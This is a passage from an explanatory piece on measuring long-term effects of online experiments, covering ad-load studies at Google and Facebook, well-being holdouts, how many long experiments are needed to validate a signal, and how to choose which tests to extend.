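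*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that users' learning depended on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked. The learning followed roughly exponential curves, with a similar speed for all ten changes plotted. Google then halved the number of ads in mobile search over two years, which benefited both users and the business. Short tests could have supported showing more ads instead.

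Each study usually took about three months, so even Google had very few data points for predicting long-term effects. Three months may also have been too short for some changes. Sigerson and colleagues note that the learned effects in mobile search were still growing after many weeks, and at Pandora listeners' response to ads took 12 to 15 months to level off.

The feed's operator can use both designs. At the end of the holdout, it could give everyone the same feed, then repeat the survey three months later to see whether any effect on satisfaction lasts. It could also use the group that changes daily to test the survey. One day on a new feed can hardly make people more satisfied with their lives, so if it changes their answers, the feed is probably affecting how they answer the question.

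### From visits to life satisfaction

Facebook's ad-free group shows that use can be a poor guide to how much people value a service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who didn't, but the two groups valued it about equally. The researchers measured this by offering 53,166 people money to give up Facebook for a month, with a chance that the offer would be carried out. The median price was $31.04 with ads and $31.95 without, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −$3.06 to $1.25. The survey covered only active users, so it missed anyone ads had driven away. In the deactivation experiments, people felt slightly better when they stopped using Facebook.

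In 2018 Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare general well-being under its ranking for "meaningful social interactions" with that in a six-month holdout, and found no difference, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If half of the respondents were in the holdout, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 SD, so a large benefit or harm at six months is unlikely. If well-being responds as slowly as in the feed's illustration, the survey could still have missed a final effect of nearly 0.03 SD.

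The same experimental designs can be used to study life satisfaction, and the warning that a worse service can increase activity still applies. The finding that reversals are rare does not carry over to life satisfaction, because it mostly compares early use with later use. An early satisfaction survey probably predicts the direction of later satisfaction better than visits do, but the Netflix and workshop evidence doesn't test this.

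### How many long experiments are enough

The workshop's participants agreed that a few long experiments can be very useful for checking a signal. One large holdout is enough to show that an index has badly overestimated a benefit, but showing that a signal is reliable takes many more experiments. If a signal gets the direction right in all five of five long experiments, it could still be wrong about direction as often as 45% of the time, the upper 95% confidence limit. That limit falls to 26% with ten experiments, about 10% with 30, and 5% with 60. Each experiment also has to be large enough to establish the direction of the long-run effect.

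Learning the weights of an index is harder. With four signals and four experiments, an analyst can always find weights that fit perfectly, even if the signals are useless. Even one signal's correlation with the long-run effects is hard to estimate. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the company could measure every effect without error, 20 experiments would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.17, and reducing this to 0.1 would take nearly 60. With sampling error, it would take at least the 115 large tests in the earlier calculation. A company with only a few long experiments should therefore use them to check a simple signal rather than build a complicated one.

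The way companies choose which tests to extend makes the evidence less reliable. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies are especially likely to end obviously bad tests early, so the archive contains fewer harmful changes than helpful ones. It also leaves out changes that start badly but later recover, so reversals look rarer than they are.

Extending only the early winners, by contrast, makes benefits seem to fade. In the earlier example with 20 variants, only about a tenth of the winner's estimated effect was real. If the company repeated the test a year later with new users, about 90% of the benefit would seem to have disappeared, even if the true effect hadn't changed.

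The company can avoid both distortions by deciding at random, before any results arrive, which tests to extend. If it runs 400 tests a year and extends one in 20, it will have 60 long experiments after three years. It should keep them running even when the early results are disappointing, unless users face serious harm.

Measuring life satisfaction in every extended test would be too expensive for most companies. Twenty tests a year with 8,400 answers in each of two groups would need 336,000 answers, or about 6.7 million invitations at a 5% response rate. The operator could instead use most of the extended tests to compare early and later results for visits, regret or sleep, and save the life satisfaction survey for the annual holdout and one or two major changes. The operator should also extend extra tests of content quality and pricing, where reversals seem most likely, but count them separately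 so that they don't make reversals look more common than they are.
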